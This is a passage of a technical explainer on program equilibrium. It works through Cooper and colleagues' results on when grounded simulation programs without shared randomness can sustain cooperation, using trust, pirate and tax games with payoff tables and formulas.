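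The prisoner's dilemma escapes the problem because its payoffs are sums of separate contributions from the two players, which leaves no term for coincidences.

Even with a term for coincidences, rare deviations are not always profitable. Suppose the money in the trust game tripled to $9 and a fair player 2 still returned $4, keeping 5. A greedy player 2 would still get 4 more than a fair one, but a fair player would now lose 5 if punished. With private coins and ε close to 0, the deviator would get (1 − *q*)(5 + 4*q*) = 5 − *q* − 4*q*², which is below 5 for every positive *q*. In the original game, a fair player 2 has only 2 to lose, which is too little to offset a gain of 4. Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a condition for any game.

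Player 1 could deter player 2 with a program that received the probability *q* itself, rather than a sample, and was certain to keep the money whenever *q* was above 0. This deterrence depends on the program's advance commitment as well as on the better information. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a different model, in which Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the exact probabilities with which Bob's robot acts, and then chooses whatever is best for her. She can lend the robot $100,000 or walk away. If she lends and the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, it steals the loan.

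Suppose Bob has a robot that always cooperates, and he swaps it for one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Alice learns this but lends anyway, because she still expects to gain $18,800 before the cost of the simulation. Bob can keep lowering the rate to about 83 per cent, where she roughly breaks even on the loan before counting that cost. But then the simulation no longer earns back what she paid for it, so she has no reason to buy it. Without it, she can lend blindly or walk away, and in the only equilibrium she walks away. If she could predict the robot's actual action, the game would have an equilibrium that is better for both.

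## Why do several punishing players not solve the problem?

A second punisher makes it less likely that a deviation goes unnoticed. If pirate 1 defects with probability *q*, and pirates 2 and 3 each simulate pirate 1 on their own random numbers, both miss the deviation with probability (1 − *q*)². But in the pirate game, a defector can take 14 pieces unless both of the others hire lawyers, and they both notice the deviation with probability only *q*². Cooper and colleagues use this game to show that three grounded simulation programs with private randomness can't keep all the pirates cooperating for 10 pieces each.

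Pirate 1 defects when the persistent coin's value is below *q*. In the following example, ε is 0.1, *q* is 0.75, and each pirate has a separate list of random numbers.

| Pirate | List | First number below 0.1 | Next number (the coin) | Action in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52, 0.08, 0.31, … | 0.08 | 0.31 | defects |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.41, 0.06, 0.88, … | 0.06 | 0.88 | cooperates |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.64, 0.02, 0.17, … | 0.02 | 0.17 | hires a lawyer |

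Pirate 2's program runs pirate 1's program on numbers from pirate 2's own list. The coin in that list is 0.88, so pirate 2 records cooperation in both simulated rounds. The coin in pirate 3's list is 0.17, so pirate 3 records defection in both. Only pirate 3 hires a lawyer, so pirate 1 gets 14 and the others get nothing.

Pirate 3's record also includes a punishment that works. In its first simulated round, pirate 1 defects and the others cooperate because they have no history. In the second, the simulated pirates 2 and 3 both respond to that defection by hiring lawyers, and pirate 1 is left with 9. But the real pirate 2 hasn't seen either of these rounds. Oesterheld told Filan that without shared randomness, the back-and-forth in each program's simulations is "complete fiction". One punisher may act as if both were punishing the deviator, while the other acts as if everyone were cooperating.

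Filan suggested that one punisher might also mistake another for the original offender. Oesterheld doubted this because everyone in a given simulation runs on the same random numbers, so the history also contains the defection that the simulated punisher was responding to. In pirate 3's history, for example, pirate 1 defects one round before anybody hires a lawyer.

### Punishing with lawyers

Let ε be close to 0, so that the programs almost always simulate at least one round. Pirates 2 and 3 each hire a lawyer with probability *q*, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the game. With probability *q*² both hire one, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 10 from cooperating or 14 from defecting, which averages 10 + 4*q*. The expected payoff is

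9*q*² + (1 − *q*²)(10 + 4*q*) = 10 + 4*q* − *q*² − 4*q*³.

For small *q*, the gain of 4*q* is much larger than the other two terms. If pirate 1 defects one time in ten, both of the others hire lawyers in one game out of a hundred, and exactly one of them does in 18 out of a hundred. A lone lawyer costs pirate 1 nothing, but costs the pirate who hired it a piece of gold whenever pirate 1 cooperates. Pirate 1's expected payoff is 10.39.

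Pirate 1 does best by defecting half the time, which yields an expected 11.25 pieces and leaves pirates 2 and 3 with only 5.88 each. The lawyers deter pirate 1 only if *q* + 4*q*² is at least 4, so *q* must be at least about 0.88.

### Punishing by defecting

Pirates 2 and 3 can also respond to a recorded defection by defecting themselves. One of them is enough to leave a cooperating pirate 1 with nothing. But if pirate 1 defects as well, pirate 1 still gets 14, because the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each. Pirate 1 therefore gets 14 with probability *q*, and gets 10 only when all three cooperate:

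14*q* + 10(1 − *q*)³.

This punishment works well against rare deviations. For small *q*, pirate 1 gains about 4*q* by defecting, but each of the other two reduces pirate 1's payoff by about 10*q* by defecting when pirate 1 cooperates, for a net loss of about 16*q*. The others can hurt pirate 1 only when pirate 1 cooperates, so they have fewer chances to do so if pirate 1 defects more often. The punishment deters pirate 1 from defecting as long as 30*q* is at most 16 + 10*q*², which holds for *q* up to about 0.69.

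The table gives pirate 1's expected payoff, compared with 10 for always cooperating.

| *q* | The others hire lawyers | The others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.25 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.50 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.65 | 11.08 | 9.53 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.85 | 10.22 | 11.93 |
| 0.90 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Pirate 1 gains from rare deviations if the others use the lawyer punishment, but not if they use the defection punishment. When *q* is between about 0.69 and 0.88, pirate 1 gains whichever punishment they use. Cooper and colleagues use *q* = 3/4, and this one deviation is enough to show that the cooperative outcome isn't an equilibrium.

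Pirates 2 and 3 can't choose the punishment to suit the deviation, because with the persistent coin, a history with defections looks the same whether *q* is 0.1 or 0.9. At *q* = 3/4, knowing the value wouldn't help them. Simulating less often makes things worse for them. With ε at 0.1, pirate 1 gets about 11.18 against lawyers and 10.76 against defection.

The lawyers example is consistent with Oesterheld's remark that low-probability deviations are usually the bigger problem. In the pirate example, Pirate 1 needs a high *q* only because the others have a second punishment that stops the rare deviations.

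The defection punishment would be useless if all three pirates shared one coin, because pirates 2 and 3 would defect only when pirate 1 did. Pirate 1 would then get 14 pieces when defecting and 10 when cooperating. With private coins, the punishment works because pirates 2 and 3 sometimes defect while pirate 1 is cooperating and has 10 pieces to lose.

### Mixing the two punishments

One punishment fails for low *q* and the other for high *q*, so a mixture might work where one alone fails. After recording a defection, each punisher would defect with some probability and otherwise hire a lawyer.

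Cooper and colleagues show that having several punishers doesn't help. Once one punisher defects, the other's lawyer makes no difference to pirate 1, who gets 14 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, just as if both punishers had defected. So when both have recorded a defection, pirate 1's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs under the two pure punishments, where the weight on defection is the chance that at least one punisher defects. When only one has recorded it, that punisher can hurt pirate 1 only by defecting. One punisher defects less often than at least one of two does, so pirate 1 gets at least that average.

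At *q* = 3/4, both pure punishments leave pirate 1 with more than 10, so every mixture does too. If the punishers toss fair coins to choose between lawyers and defection, pirate 1 gets about 10.91. If pirate 2 always defects in response and pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 gets about 11.13, because one lawyer alone has no effect.

### If the punishers always agreed

Pirates 2 and 3 might do better if they shared a random sequence that pirate 1's program did not receive. They would then record the same history and always punish together, but whether they punished would still not depend on what pirate 1 does in the game. Cooper and colleagues don't work out this case, but the same kind of arithmetic applies.

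Both punishers now act with probability *q*. If they hire lawyers, pirate 1's expected payoff is

9*q* + (1 − *q*)(10 + 4*q*) = 10 + 3*q* − 4*q*²,

and if they defect, it is

14*q* + 10(1 − *q*)².

Lawyers now deter pirate 1 when *q* is at least 0.75, and defection when *q* is at most 0.6.

| *q* | Both hire lawyers together | Both defect together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.26 | 9.50 |
| 0.50 | 10.50 | 9.50 |
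| 0.65 | 10.26 | 10.33 |
| 0.70 | 10.14 | 10.70 |
| 0.80 | 9.84 | 11.60 |

Between 0.6 and 0.75, pirate 1 still gains whichever punishment they choose. They have only two options, because any response in which at least one of them defects affects pirate 1 in the same way as both defecting.

Agreement makes the lawyers more effective, because two lawyers are useful only together. But it makes defections less effective, because either defector alone can ruin a cooperating pirate 1, so two defectors do more damage by defecting on different occasions.

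In the lawyer example, we can separate the effects of the two kinds of independence. When both hire lawyers, pirate 1 loses 1 piece if he cooperates and 5 if he defects. So pirate 1's expected payoff is always 10 + 4*q*, minus the probability that both hire lawyers, minus four times the probability that both hire lawyers while pirate 1 defects.

| Who shares random numbers | Both hire lawyers | Both hire lawyers while pirate 1 defects | Pirate 1's expected payoff | At *q* = 0.1 |
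|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pirates | *q* | *q* | 10 − *q* | 9.90 |
| Pirates 2 and 3 only | *q* | *q*² | 10 + 3*q* − 4*q*² | 10.26 |
| Nobody | *q*² | *q*³ | 10 + 4*q* − *q*² − 4*q*³ | 10.39 |

The punishers hire lawyers just as often in the second row as in the first, but the timing no longer matches pirate 1's defections. They mostly hire when pirate 1 is cooperating and has only one piece to lose. In the third row, their timing also no longer matches each other's, so most lawyers are hired by one punisher alone. At *q* = 0.1, the first change adds 0.36 to pirate 1's payoff, which is already enough to make defecting worthwhile, and the second adds another 0.13.

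### A punishment that needs 99 people

In another game from the paper by Cooper and colleagues, the only problem is that the punishing players may fail to act together. A government can remain a liberal democracy or become a dictatorship, and 99 citizens can each pay or evade taxes. The agreed outcome is democracy with everyone paying, which gives the government 0. A dictatorship gives it 1 unless all 99 citizens evade. If they all evade, the government is overthrown and gets −100, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. A democracy in which some but not all citizens evade gives it −10.

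Cooper and colleagues use this game for a more general result, but the persistent coin works here as well. Suppose the government becomes a dictatorship with probability 0.93, and each citizen evades taxes after recording a dictatorship. Each citizen then evades with probability 0.93, but the probability that all 99 evade together is 0.93⁹⁹, less than one in a thousand. With ε close to 0, the government's expected payoff is about 0.15, so it gains by deviating.

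If the citizens shared a random sequence that the government's program did not receive, they would all evade together with probability 0.93. The government would then expect to lose about 93. Many of these revolts would be against a democracy, but the government would still lose 100 in each.

Even with private randomness, the government doesn't gain by rarely being a dictatorship. If it is a dictatorship with probability 0.1, each citizen evades one time in ten, so at least one of the 99 citizens almost always evades. The government is usually a democracy when they do, and its expected payoff is about −8.9. As in the pirate game, a single punisher can do enough damage to deter rare deviations, but deterring frequent ones requires everyone to punish at once.

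### Teams that can't correlate their moves

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), von Stengel and Koller introduced what Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals call adversarial team games, in which a team with a common goal faces a single adversary and its members can't coordinate their actions. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) defines a team-maxmin equilibrium as the team's best strategies under this restriction.

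The minimax payoff in the folk theorems for program games is defined under the same restriction, which removes most of the three teammates' chance of winning the heads-or-tails game.

Pirates 2 and 3 have difficulty punishing because they have to find out separately whether there is anyone to punish, and they often reach different answers. The members of a team in von Stengel and Koller's sense know from the start that they face an adversary. The punishment itself requires no randomness, since pirates 2 and 3 can hold pirate 1 to 9 pieces by both hiring lawyers every time. Correlating their moves couldn't lower his payoff further, because he gets at least 9 by always defecting, whatever they do.

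### Players who observe different signals

Repeated games with private monitoring, where each player sees only a private signal of what the others did in the last round, are a closer match. If they all saw the same public signal instead, they could use it to switch to punishment together.

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, studied signals that are private but almost public, meaning that a player who receives a signal can be nearly certain that the others received the corresponding one. An equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers the prescribed action survives the change from public signals if behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals. It typically fails if an early signal can affect behaviour indefinitely, as when players punish forever after one bad signal. A player's own record can then prescribe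 one course of action while the player is almost sure that everyone else's prescribes another.

The pirates' records differ much more than this. If pirate 2 has recorded a defection, pirate 3 has recorded one with probability *q*. So if *q* is 0.05, pirate 2 could be 95 per cent sure that pirate 3 has recorded only cooperation. Relying only on recent rounds doesn't help, because with the persistent coin the two pirates disagree about the last round just as often as about the whole history.

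The comparison is limited, though, because Mailath and Morris ask whether players still want to follow their strategies after what they have seen. By that standard the lawyer punishment would often fail, because a pirate who has recorded a defection and expects to be the only one hiring a lawyer would rather save the fee. At *q* = 0.1 and with ε close to 0, pirate 3 would expect 8.19 pieces from hiring a lawyer and 9 from cooperating, and hiring is better only when *q* is above about 0.28. A program doesn't make this choice, and the lawyer punishment fails in the program game even though both programs are certain to carry it out whenever they record a defection.

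The rounds of a repeated game also really happen. Players learn something from their signals about what a deviator actually did, and punishers who start at different times still have later rounds in which to act together. Private monitoring therefore doesn't rule out cooperation in general, and Mailath and Morris mention several folk theorems for games of this kind. In the program game only one round counts, and with private randomness the punisher learns nothing from a simulated defection about whether pirate 1 will defect in that round. Cooper and colleagues find that without shared randomness, the payoffs of grounded simulation programs have, in general, no simple relationship to those of a repeated game.

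Mailath and Morris take their results to underline the importance of public communication. It would help the pirates too. Suppose pirates 2 and 3, with separate random numbers, could compare their records before acting. They could both hire lawyers if both had recorded a defection, and both defect if only one of them had. With ε close to 0, pirate 1's expected payoff from using the persistent coin would be

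9*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × 14*q* + (1 − *q*)²(10 + 4*q*) = 10 − 16*q* + 39*q*² − 24*q*³.

This is below 10 for every positive *q*, and 9.81 at *q* = 3/4. The pirates would still be uncoordinated with pirate 1, but they would have two samples of pirate 1's behaviour and could choose the punishment that suits them. But in an ordinary program game, they have no way to compare records.

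## Which outcomes can still be sustained without shared randomness?

Without shared randomness, grounded simulation programs can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but not fairness in the trust game or cooperation among the pirates. Cooper and colleagues give a condition that separates the two kinds of case almost exactly. These programs can punish a deviation about as often as it happens, though not on the same occasions. An outcome can be sustained if such punishment leaves no possible deviator better off.

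Suppose the players have agreed on strategies, which may be mixed. Write *s*ᵢ for player *i*'s strategy and *v*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff. Player *i* considers a program that departs from the agreement with probability *q* and then plays a substitute strategy *s*ᵢ′. Every other player *j* has a response rule *S*ⱼ, which assigns a response, possibly a random one, to each action that *j*'s program might record as a deviation. *S*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ′) stands for the mix of responses that *s*ᵢ′ provokes. If grounded simulation programs sustain the agreement, then for every player *i*

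*v*ᵢ ≥ min over *S* of [ max over *q* and *s*ᵢ′ of *u*ᵢ( (1 − *q*)*s*ᵢ + *q* *s*ᵢ′ , (1 − *q*)*s*ⱼ + *q* *S*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ′) ) ],

where the part after the comma applies to every player *j* other than *i*.

The term before the comma is what player *i* does in the actual game, and the term after it is what each other player *j* does. With probability 1 − *q*, *j*'s simulations show nothing unusual and *j*'s program plays its agreed part; with probability *q*, they show a deviation and the program applies its response rule. The programs use separate random lists, so *u*ᵢ is the expected payoff when all these draws are independent.

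The maximum is there because player *i* can read the other programs before choosing *q* and *s*ᵢ′. The minimum is there because the punishers can choose the most effective response rules they can find, though they must do so in advance. A rule can depend on the action that a program records but not on *q*, because a persistent coin keeps *q* out of the record.

In the trust game, *s*ᵢ′ is greed and the harshest response is to keep the money. The formula then gives (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*), the payoff that made rare greed worthwhile.

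### Constant and rare deviations

At *q* = 1 the agreed strategies drop out of the formula, leaving only *s*ᵢ′ and the responses to it. Seeing a recorded action helps the punishers only if it gives them information about the real one. Suppose player *i* gets 1 for calling the same side of a coin as player *j*, and 0 otherwise. If player *i*'s program always calls heads, player *j*'s program will record heads, call tails and win. But if player *i*'s program calls each side with probability 1/2, the recorded call gives no information about the real one, and player *i* wins half the time against any response rule.

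The same is true in every game. For any response rules, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a mixture *s*ᵢ′ that is a best reply to the punishment it triggers. A best reply to any independent punishment earns at least the minimax payoff, so player *i* can always get that much. The punishers can hold player *i* to exactly that payoff by ignoring the recorded action and playing their minimax strategies. So at *q* = 1 the condition requires only that *v*ᵢ be at least the minimax payoff, as in Tennenholtz's theorem.

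For small *q*, two programs hardly ever depart from the agreement in the same game. Each departure from the agreement can then be counted on its own, as if everybody else were still keeping to it. Compare two amounts:

- what player *i* gains by switching to *s*ᵢ′ while all the others play their agreed parts;
- the most that each other player could take from player *i* by being the only one to switch, added up over those players.

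If the gain is larger than the total loss, some small *q* is profitable, so no grounded simulation programs can sustain the outcome. This corollary of the main condition generalizes the comparison between greed and punishment in the trust game.

| Game and agreed outcome | Gain from deviating alone | Most the others can take, each acting alone | Do rare deviations pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | 1 | 3 | no |
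| Trust game, money doubles | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Trust game, money triples | 4 | 5 | no |
| Pirates, all cooperate | 4 | 10 + 10 | no |

The lawyers add nothing to the last row, because a lone lawyer takes nothing from pirate 1. In general, a punishment that works only when two players act together is useless against rare deviations.

The pirates pass both tests but still can't cooperate, because the condition requires one set of response rules that works for every *q*, and no rule works at *q* = 3/4.

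### Why the condition is nearly exact

The persistent coin shows that the condition is necessary. In any equilibrium of grounded simulation programs, player *i* can switch to a program that uses this coin to choose between running the old program and deviating. When it deviates, it uses the same random number to pick an action from *s*ᵢ′, so it picks the same action in every simulation. The other programs then behave as they would against a program that always plays this action. Their behaviour defines a response rule, so player *i*'s payoff has the form given in the condition. Since the original programs are an equilibrium, this payoff can't exceed *v*ᵢ for any *q* or *s*ᵢ′.

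For the other direction, Cooper and colleagues construct programs that sustain the outcome. If the agreement calls for a mixed strategy, each player follows a fixed schedule of actions, like the fixed sequences in the theorem for shared randomness. A suitable schedule produces exactly the agreed mixture because which round is real depends on the random time step. If the programs instead tossed a coin in each round, a single action could rarely count as a deviation. Once player *i* has left the schedule, the others apply their response rules to player *i*'s latest simulated action.

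A deviating program could be more complicated than a persistent coin, for example by deviating only in late rounds or only after certain histories. But, as in the trust game, its action in the last simulated round has the same distribution as its real action. Let *q* be the probability that a history of at least one round contains a deviation, and let *s*ᵢ′ be the distribution of player *i*'s last simulated action in those histories. In all other histories, the last action is on schedule, and its distribution is close to *s*ᵢ. So every deviation can be described by some *q* and *s*ᵢ′, apart from a small error.

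The error has two causes. The programs can't punish at time step 0, and the remaining part of a schedule matches the agreed mixture only approximately. The error is proportional to *q*, and a small ε makes it as small a fraction of *q* as the players like. The proof therefore works if every deviation costs the deviator at least some fixed multiple of *q*. For some λ greater than 0, which may be tiny,

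*v*ᵢ ≥ min over *S* of [ max over *q* and *s*ᵢ′ of *u*ᵢ( … ) + λ*q* ],

with the same strategies inside *u*ᵢ as before.

In print, Cooper and colleagues subtract λ*q* instead of adding it. This looks like a sign error, because the last step of their proof requires the deviator to lose at least λ*q*. With a minus sign, a deviator could gain up to λ*q* and the condition would still hold. The trust game outcome would then satisfy it with λ = 2, since player 2's gain from greed is 2*q* − 4*q*², even though the necessary condition rules that outcome out.

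With the plus sign, the condition at *q* = 1 requires *v*ᵢ to be strictly above the minimax payoff, as the theorem for shared randomness does. The two conditions leave only the borderline outcomes undecided, where a player loses nothing from some deviation or loses an amount that shrinks faster than *q*.

### Payoffs that are sums of separate terms

Payoffs are additively separable if each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff in the condition is then a plain average:

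*u*ᵢ( … ) = (1 − *q*)*v*ᵢ + *q* *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *S*ⱼ(*s*ᵢ′)).

If this is at most *v*ᵢ when *q* is 1, it is at most *v*ᵢ for every other *q*. Punishers who can deter a player who always deviates can therefore use the same response rules to deter one who deviates only occasionally, which leaves the minimax payoff as the only remaining constraint.

Cooper and colleagues prove the corresponding folk theorem. In a game with additively separable payoffs, grounded simulation programs with private randomness can sustain any feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than the minimax payoff. A profile is feasible here if the players can achieve it by randomising independently. Shared randomness would not add any feasible profiles in these games, because it changes which actions occur together, while expected payoffs depend only on how often each action occurs.

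The proof uses the repeated game. A program sees only the list it receives, and that list has the same statistical properties whether or not the other programs receive a copy. The program therefore plays each of its actions as often with private randomness as it would with shared randomness. With shared randomness, each combination of the programs' actions occurs as often as it does in the last round of a repeated game. Private randomness preserves how often each program plays each action, but not how often the combinations occur.

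In the trust game, the combinations determine whether a deviation benefits the player who makes it. With additively separable payoffs, they have no effect, so the payoff in the program game is again ε times the total payoff in the repeated game.

### Punishment that has to hit the right player

Cooper and colleagues apply the theorem to a three-player game in which player 1 can only move money between the other two. The table shows how much each action adds to each player's payoff.

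| Action | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 takes from player 2 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Player 1 takes from player 3 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Player 2 cooperates | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Player 2 defects | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Player 3 cooperates | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 0 | +8 |

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 or player 3 could gain 5 by defecting. The harshest punishment for player 2 is for player 3 to defect and player 1 to take 3 away, which leaves player 2 with 5 if it defects. The same goes for player 3. Player 1 gets nothing if both others defect. Cooperation thus gives each player more than its minimax payoff (0, 5 and 5 respectively), so the folk theorem applies.

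The programs can all cooperate as long as the history contains no defection. Otherwise, players 2 and 3 defect, and player 1 takes from whoever defected first. Player 1's actions don't directly affect its own payoff, so it has no reason to deviate.

Suppose player 2 defects with probability *q*. Player 1 and player 3 each detect this with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), independently of each other. Each of them then costs player 2 the amount of 3, player 1 by taking it and player 3 by no longer contributing it. Player 2's gain is at most

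5*q* − (3 + 3)*q*(1 − ε) = 5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε),

which is not positive as long as ε is at most 1/6. With ε at 0.1, player 2 loses 0.4*q*, so a player who always defects gets 5.6 instead of 6.

The two punishers disagree about what happened as often as the pirates do, but this doesn't reduce the average punishment, because a lone punisher does half the damage of two. In the pirate game, a lone lawyer does no damage. When *q* is 1/2 and ε is close to 0, both punish player 2 a quarter of the time and exactly one punishes half the time, so player 2 loses 6/4 + 3/2 = 3 on average. If they always punished together, player 2 would lose 6 half the time, which also averages 3.

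If player 3 submits a differently written program that cooperates against the other two, everyone still gets 6, but the new program may punish less. If it cooperates unconditionally, only player 1 can punish player 2, who then gains at least 2*q* by defecting with probability *q*.

### Why the earlier program can't tell who started it

Oesterheld's earlier program can't sustain cooperation in this game, even though the payoffs are additively separable. The first problem is that it might not halt. If it simulated both other players whenever it didn't act immediately, both simulations would have to stop for the whole process to stop, so the probability *h* of stopping would satisfy *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². For ε below 1/2, *h* is ε/(1 − ε), so with ε at 0.1 the programs would finish only one time in nine.

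The program is sure to halt only if it runs at most one simulation on average, so player 1 must choose whom to simulate. Suppose player 1 simulates one of the other two at random and takes from that player if they defect. Let ε be close to 0, and let player 2 always defect.

Half the time, player 1 simulates player 2, sees a defection and takes 3 from player 2. The other half, player 1 simulates player 3, which has itself simulated player 2 and defects in response. Player 1 sees only player 3's defection, so it takes 3 from player 3 and gives it to player 2, the original defector. For player 2, player 1's interventions cancel out on average. Player 2 then loses only 3 from player 3's own defection, which is less than the 5 it gains by defecting.

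Player 1 could deter player 2 by simulating player 2 more often, but only if the probability of simulating player 2 exceeded the probability of simulating player 3 by more than 2/3. Deterring player 3 would require the opposite, so player 1 cannot deter both. Cooper and colleagues find that the reverse policy, where player 1 takes from the player who was not simulated, fails for a similar reason. A grounded simulation program avoids this problem because its history shows who defected first.

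The order of events doesn't always matter. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator adds 1 to every player's payoff, and each defector keeps 2 instead. Cooper and colleagues show that the earlier program can sustain cooperation there by simulating one of the other two players at random and copying the result. If player 1 defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with probability

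*q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε),

counting the times when they copy each other. Player 1 gains *q* and loses twice this amount, so deviating doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 1/3. Defection hurts everyone, and a punisher who has simulated the wrong player still punishes the right one.

### Agreeing to be greedy half the time

The earlier program also falls short with only two players if the agreement includes some greed. Cooper and colleagues show this with a milder trust game, in which a greedy player 2 still returns $2 of the $6.

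| | Player 2 is charitable | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |

An agreement that player 2 will always be charitable is one of the borderline cases. Player 2 gains an extra 2 by being greedy, and a charitable player 2 loses 2 if player 1 keeps the money. With ε close to 0, a player 2 who is greedy with probability *q* gets (1 − *q*)(2 + 2*q*) = 2 − 2*q*². This is below 2, so the outcome satisfies the necessary condition. But the loss of 2*q*² shrinks faster than *q*, so no λ above 0 is small enough to satisfy the sufficient condition.

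In fact, the agreement fails for every positive ε, though only just. Player 1 punishes with probability *q*(1 − ε), and player 2 gets

2 + 2ε*q* − 2(1 − ε)*q*²,

which is more than 2 for small *q*. With ε at 0.1, player 2 does best by being greedy about 5.6 per cent of the time, and gains about half a cent.

An agreement that treats player 2 better is easier to enforce. Suppose player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is greedy half the time, so each gets about 3. Player 2 could then gain only 1 more by always being greedy, and would lose 3 if player 1 kept the money.

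If player 2 tossed a coin in each round, player 1 would often see player 2 be greedy and couldn't tell whether that was part of the agreement. Cooper and colleagues therefore have player 2 follow a schedule, charitable in odd-numbered rounds and greedy in even-numbered ones. Player 1's program keeps the money if the last simulated round is odd-numbered and player 2 was greedy in it. Otherwise it sends the money. Earlier rounds are slightly more likely to be the real one, so player 2 is greedy slightly less than half the time. When ε is 0.1, the figure is about 47 per cent, and player 2 gets 2.95 while player 1 gets 3.05.

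Suppose player 2 uses a persistent coin to be greedy in every round with probability *q*, and otherwise follows the schedule. With ε close to 0, player 2 is greedy with probability (1 + *q*)/2, and so gets 3 + *q* on average if player 1 sends the money. Player 1 can detect the deviation only when the last simulated round has an odd number, which is about half the time. Player 1 therefore keeps the money with probability *q*/2, and player 2's expected payoff is

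(1 − *q*/2)(3 + *q*) = 3 − *q*/2 − *q*²/2.

This is below 3 for every positive *q*. The loss is at least *q*/2, which easily allows a positive λ. Better timing doesn't help player 2, because the last simulated round is a fair sample of what player 2's program does. The agreement holds for ε up to about 0.29.

Cooper and colleagues give a larger loss for the deviator, *q*(2 + *q*), assuming that player 1 punishes with probability *q*. Player 1 can do this by checking every odd-numbered round in the history instead of only the last round.

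| *q* | Player 2's payoff, last round checked | Player 2's payoff, all odd rounds checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The first of these two policies, like Oesterheld's earlier program, checks no action except the last one. But it also uses the length of the history, which shows whether greed was scheduled. The earlier program has no round numbers, so it can't distinguish scheduled greed from extra greed. If the agreement requires player 1 always to send the money, the program has to send it after a greedy action as well as after a charitable one. It then never punishes player 2, who can be greedy every time and get 4.

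Player 1 could use the earlier program to discourage extra greed, but only by punishing the agreed amount too. With ε close to 0, suppose the program keeps the money half the time after it sees greed. A player 2 who is greedy with probability *g* then gets

(1 − *g*/2)(2 + 2*g*) = 2 + *g* − *g*²,

which is highest at *g* = 1/2. Player 2 would choose the agreed amount of greed, but player 1 would keep the money in a quarter of all games, and player 2 would get 2.25 instead of about 3.

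## Does simulating the other player more often help?

Simulating player 2 more often does help in the trust game. A grounded simulation program gets only one toss of player 2's persistent coin, because all its simulated rounds reuse the same numbers. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving player 1 a program that runs player 2's program twice on separate numbers, for instance the odd-numbered entries of its list for one run and the even-numbered entries for the other. Player 1's program sends the money only if both runs are fair. Player 2's agreed program is always fair and doesn't simulate anyone.

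If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability *q*, the coin has a separate value in each run. Both runs are fair with probability (1 − *q*)², and player 2's expected payoff is

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2(1 − 3*q*² + 2*q*³).

This is never above 2, because 3*q*² is at least as large as 2*q*³ for every *q* from 0 to 1. Player 1 has no reason to deviate either, since 4 is player 1's highest possible payoff. So the two programs form an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair. They don't need an ε, because player 2's program stops at once and player 1's can simulate it every time.

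| *q* | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.020 | 1.999 | 1.979 |
| 0.05 | 2.090 | 1.986 | 1.886 |
| 0.25 | 2.250 | 1.688 | 1.266 |
| 0.50 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

With two runs, a player who is very rarely greedy almost breaks even. With three, greed costs about 2*q* even when it is rare.

A second simulation deters greed only by making punishment more frequent, and the punishments are still badly timed. If player 2 is greedy 5 per cent of the time and player 1 simulates twice, player 1 keeps the money in 9.75 per cent of games, but player 2 would have been fair in 95 per cent of those.

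### How many samples are enough?

Write *G* for what a player gains by deviating unpunished, and *L* for what a player who keeps to the agreement loses when punished. If the punisher takes *k* independent samples and reacts to any deviation, it punishes with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, which is about *kq* for small *q*. The deviator gains about *Gq* and loses about *kqL*. Punishment and deviation coincide too rarely to matter, so rare deviations don't pay if

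*k* × *L* ≥ *G*,

apart from borderline cases where the two sides are equal and the smaller terms decide. In the trust game *G* is 4 and *L* is 2, so two samples are enough. If a fair player 2 returned $5.50 and kept only 50 cents, *G* would be 5.50 and player 1 would need 11. Oesterheld told Filan that a player who is the only one simulating could run 10,000 simulations. That would deter greed even if a fair player 2 kept only a tenth of a cent.

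In trust games like these, the rule also covers frequent greed. A punished player 2 gets nothing, whether greedy or fair, so the expected payoff is (1 − *q*)^*k* × (*L* + *Gq*). Its slope is

(1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1) × [*G* − *kL* − (*k* + 1)*Gq*],

which is never positive if *kL* is at least *G*.

In other games, extra samples can stop rare deviations without stopping frequent ones. Take the three-player game in which player 1 can move money between the other two, and suppose players 2 and 3 submit programs that always cooperate. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and player 1 can take away 3. Two samples satisfy the rule, since 2 × 3 is more than 5. But player 2's expected gain is

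5*q* − 3[1 − (1 − *q*)²] = −*q* + 3*q*²,

which is positive once *q* is above 1/3. A player who always defects gains 2 however often player 1 looks, because one sample already reveals the defection and the punishment is too weak.

Sampling also relies on player 1's commitment to punish. If player 1 knew *q* almost exactly but did whatever paid best, player 2 could be greedy a quarter of the time and still receive the money, just as Bob's robot could sometimes defect and still get the loan. The two-sample program has less information but does better because it keeps the money after a single greedy run, even when sending it would pay more.

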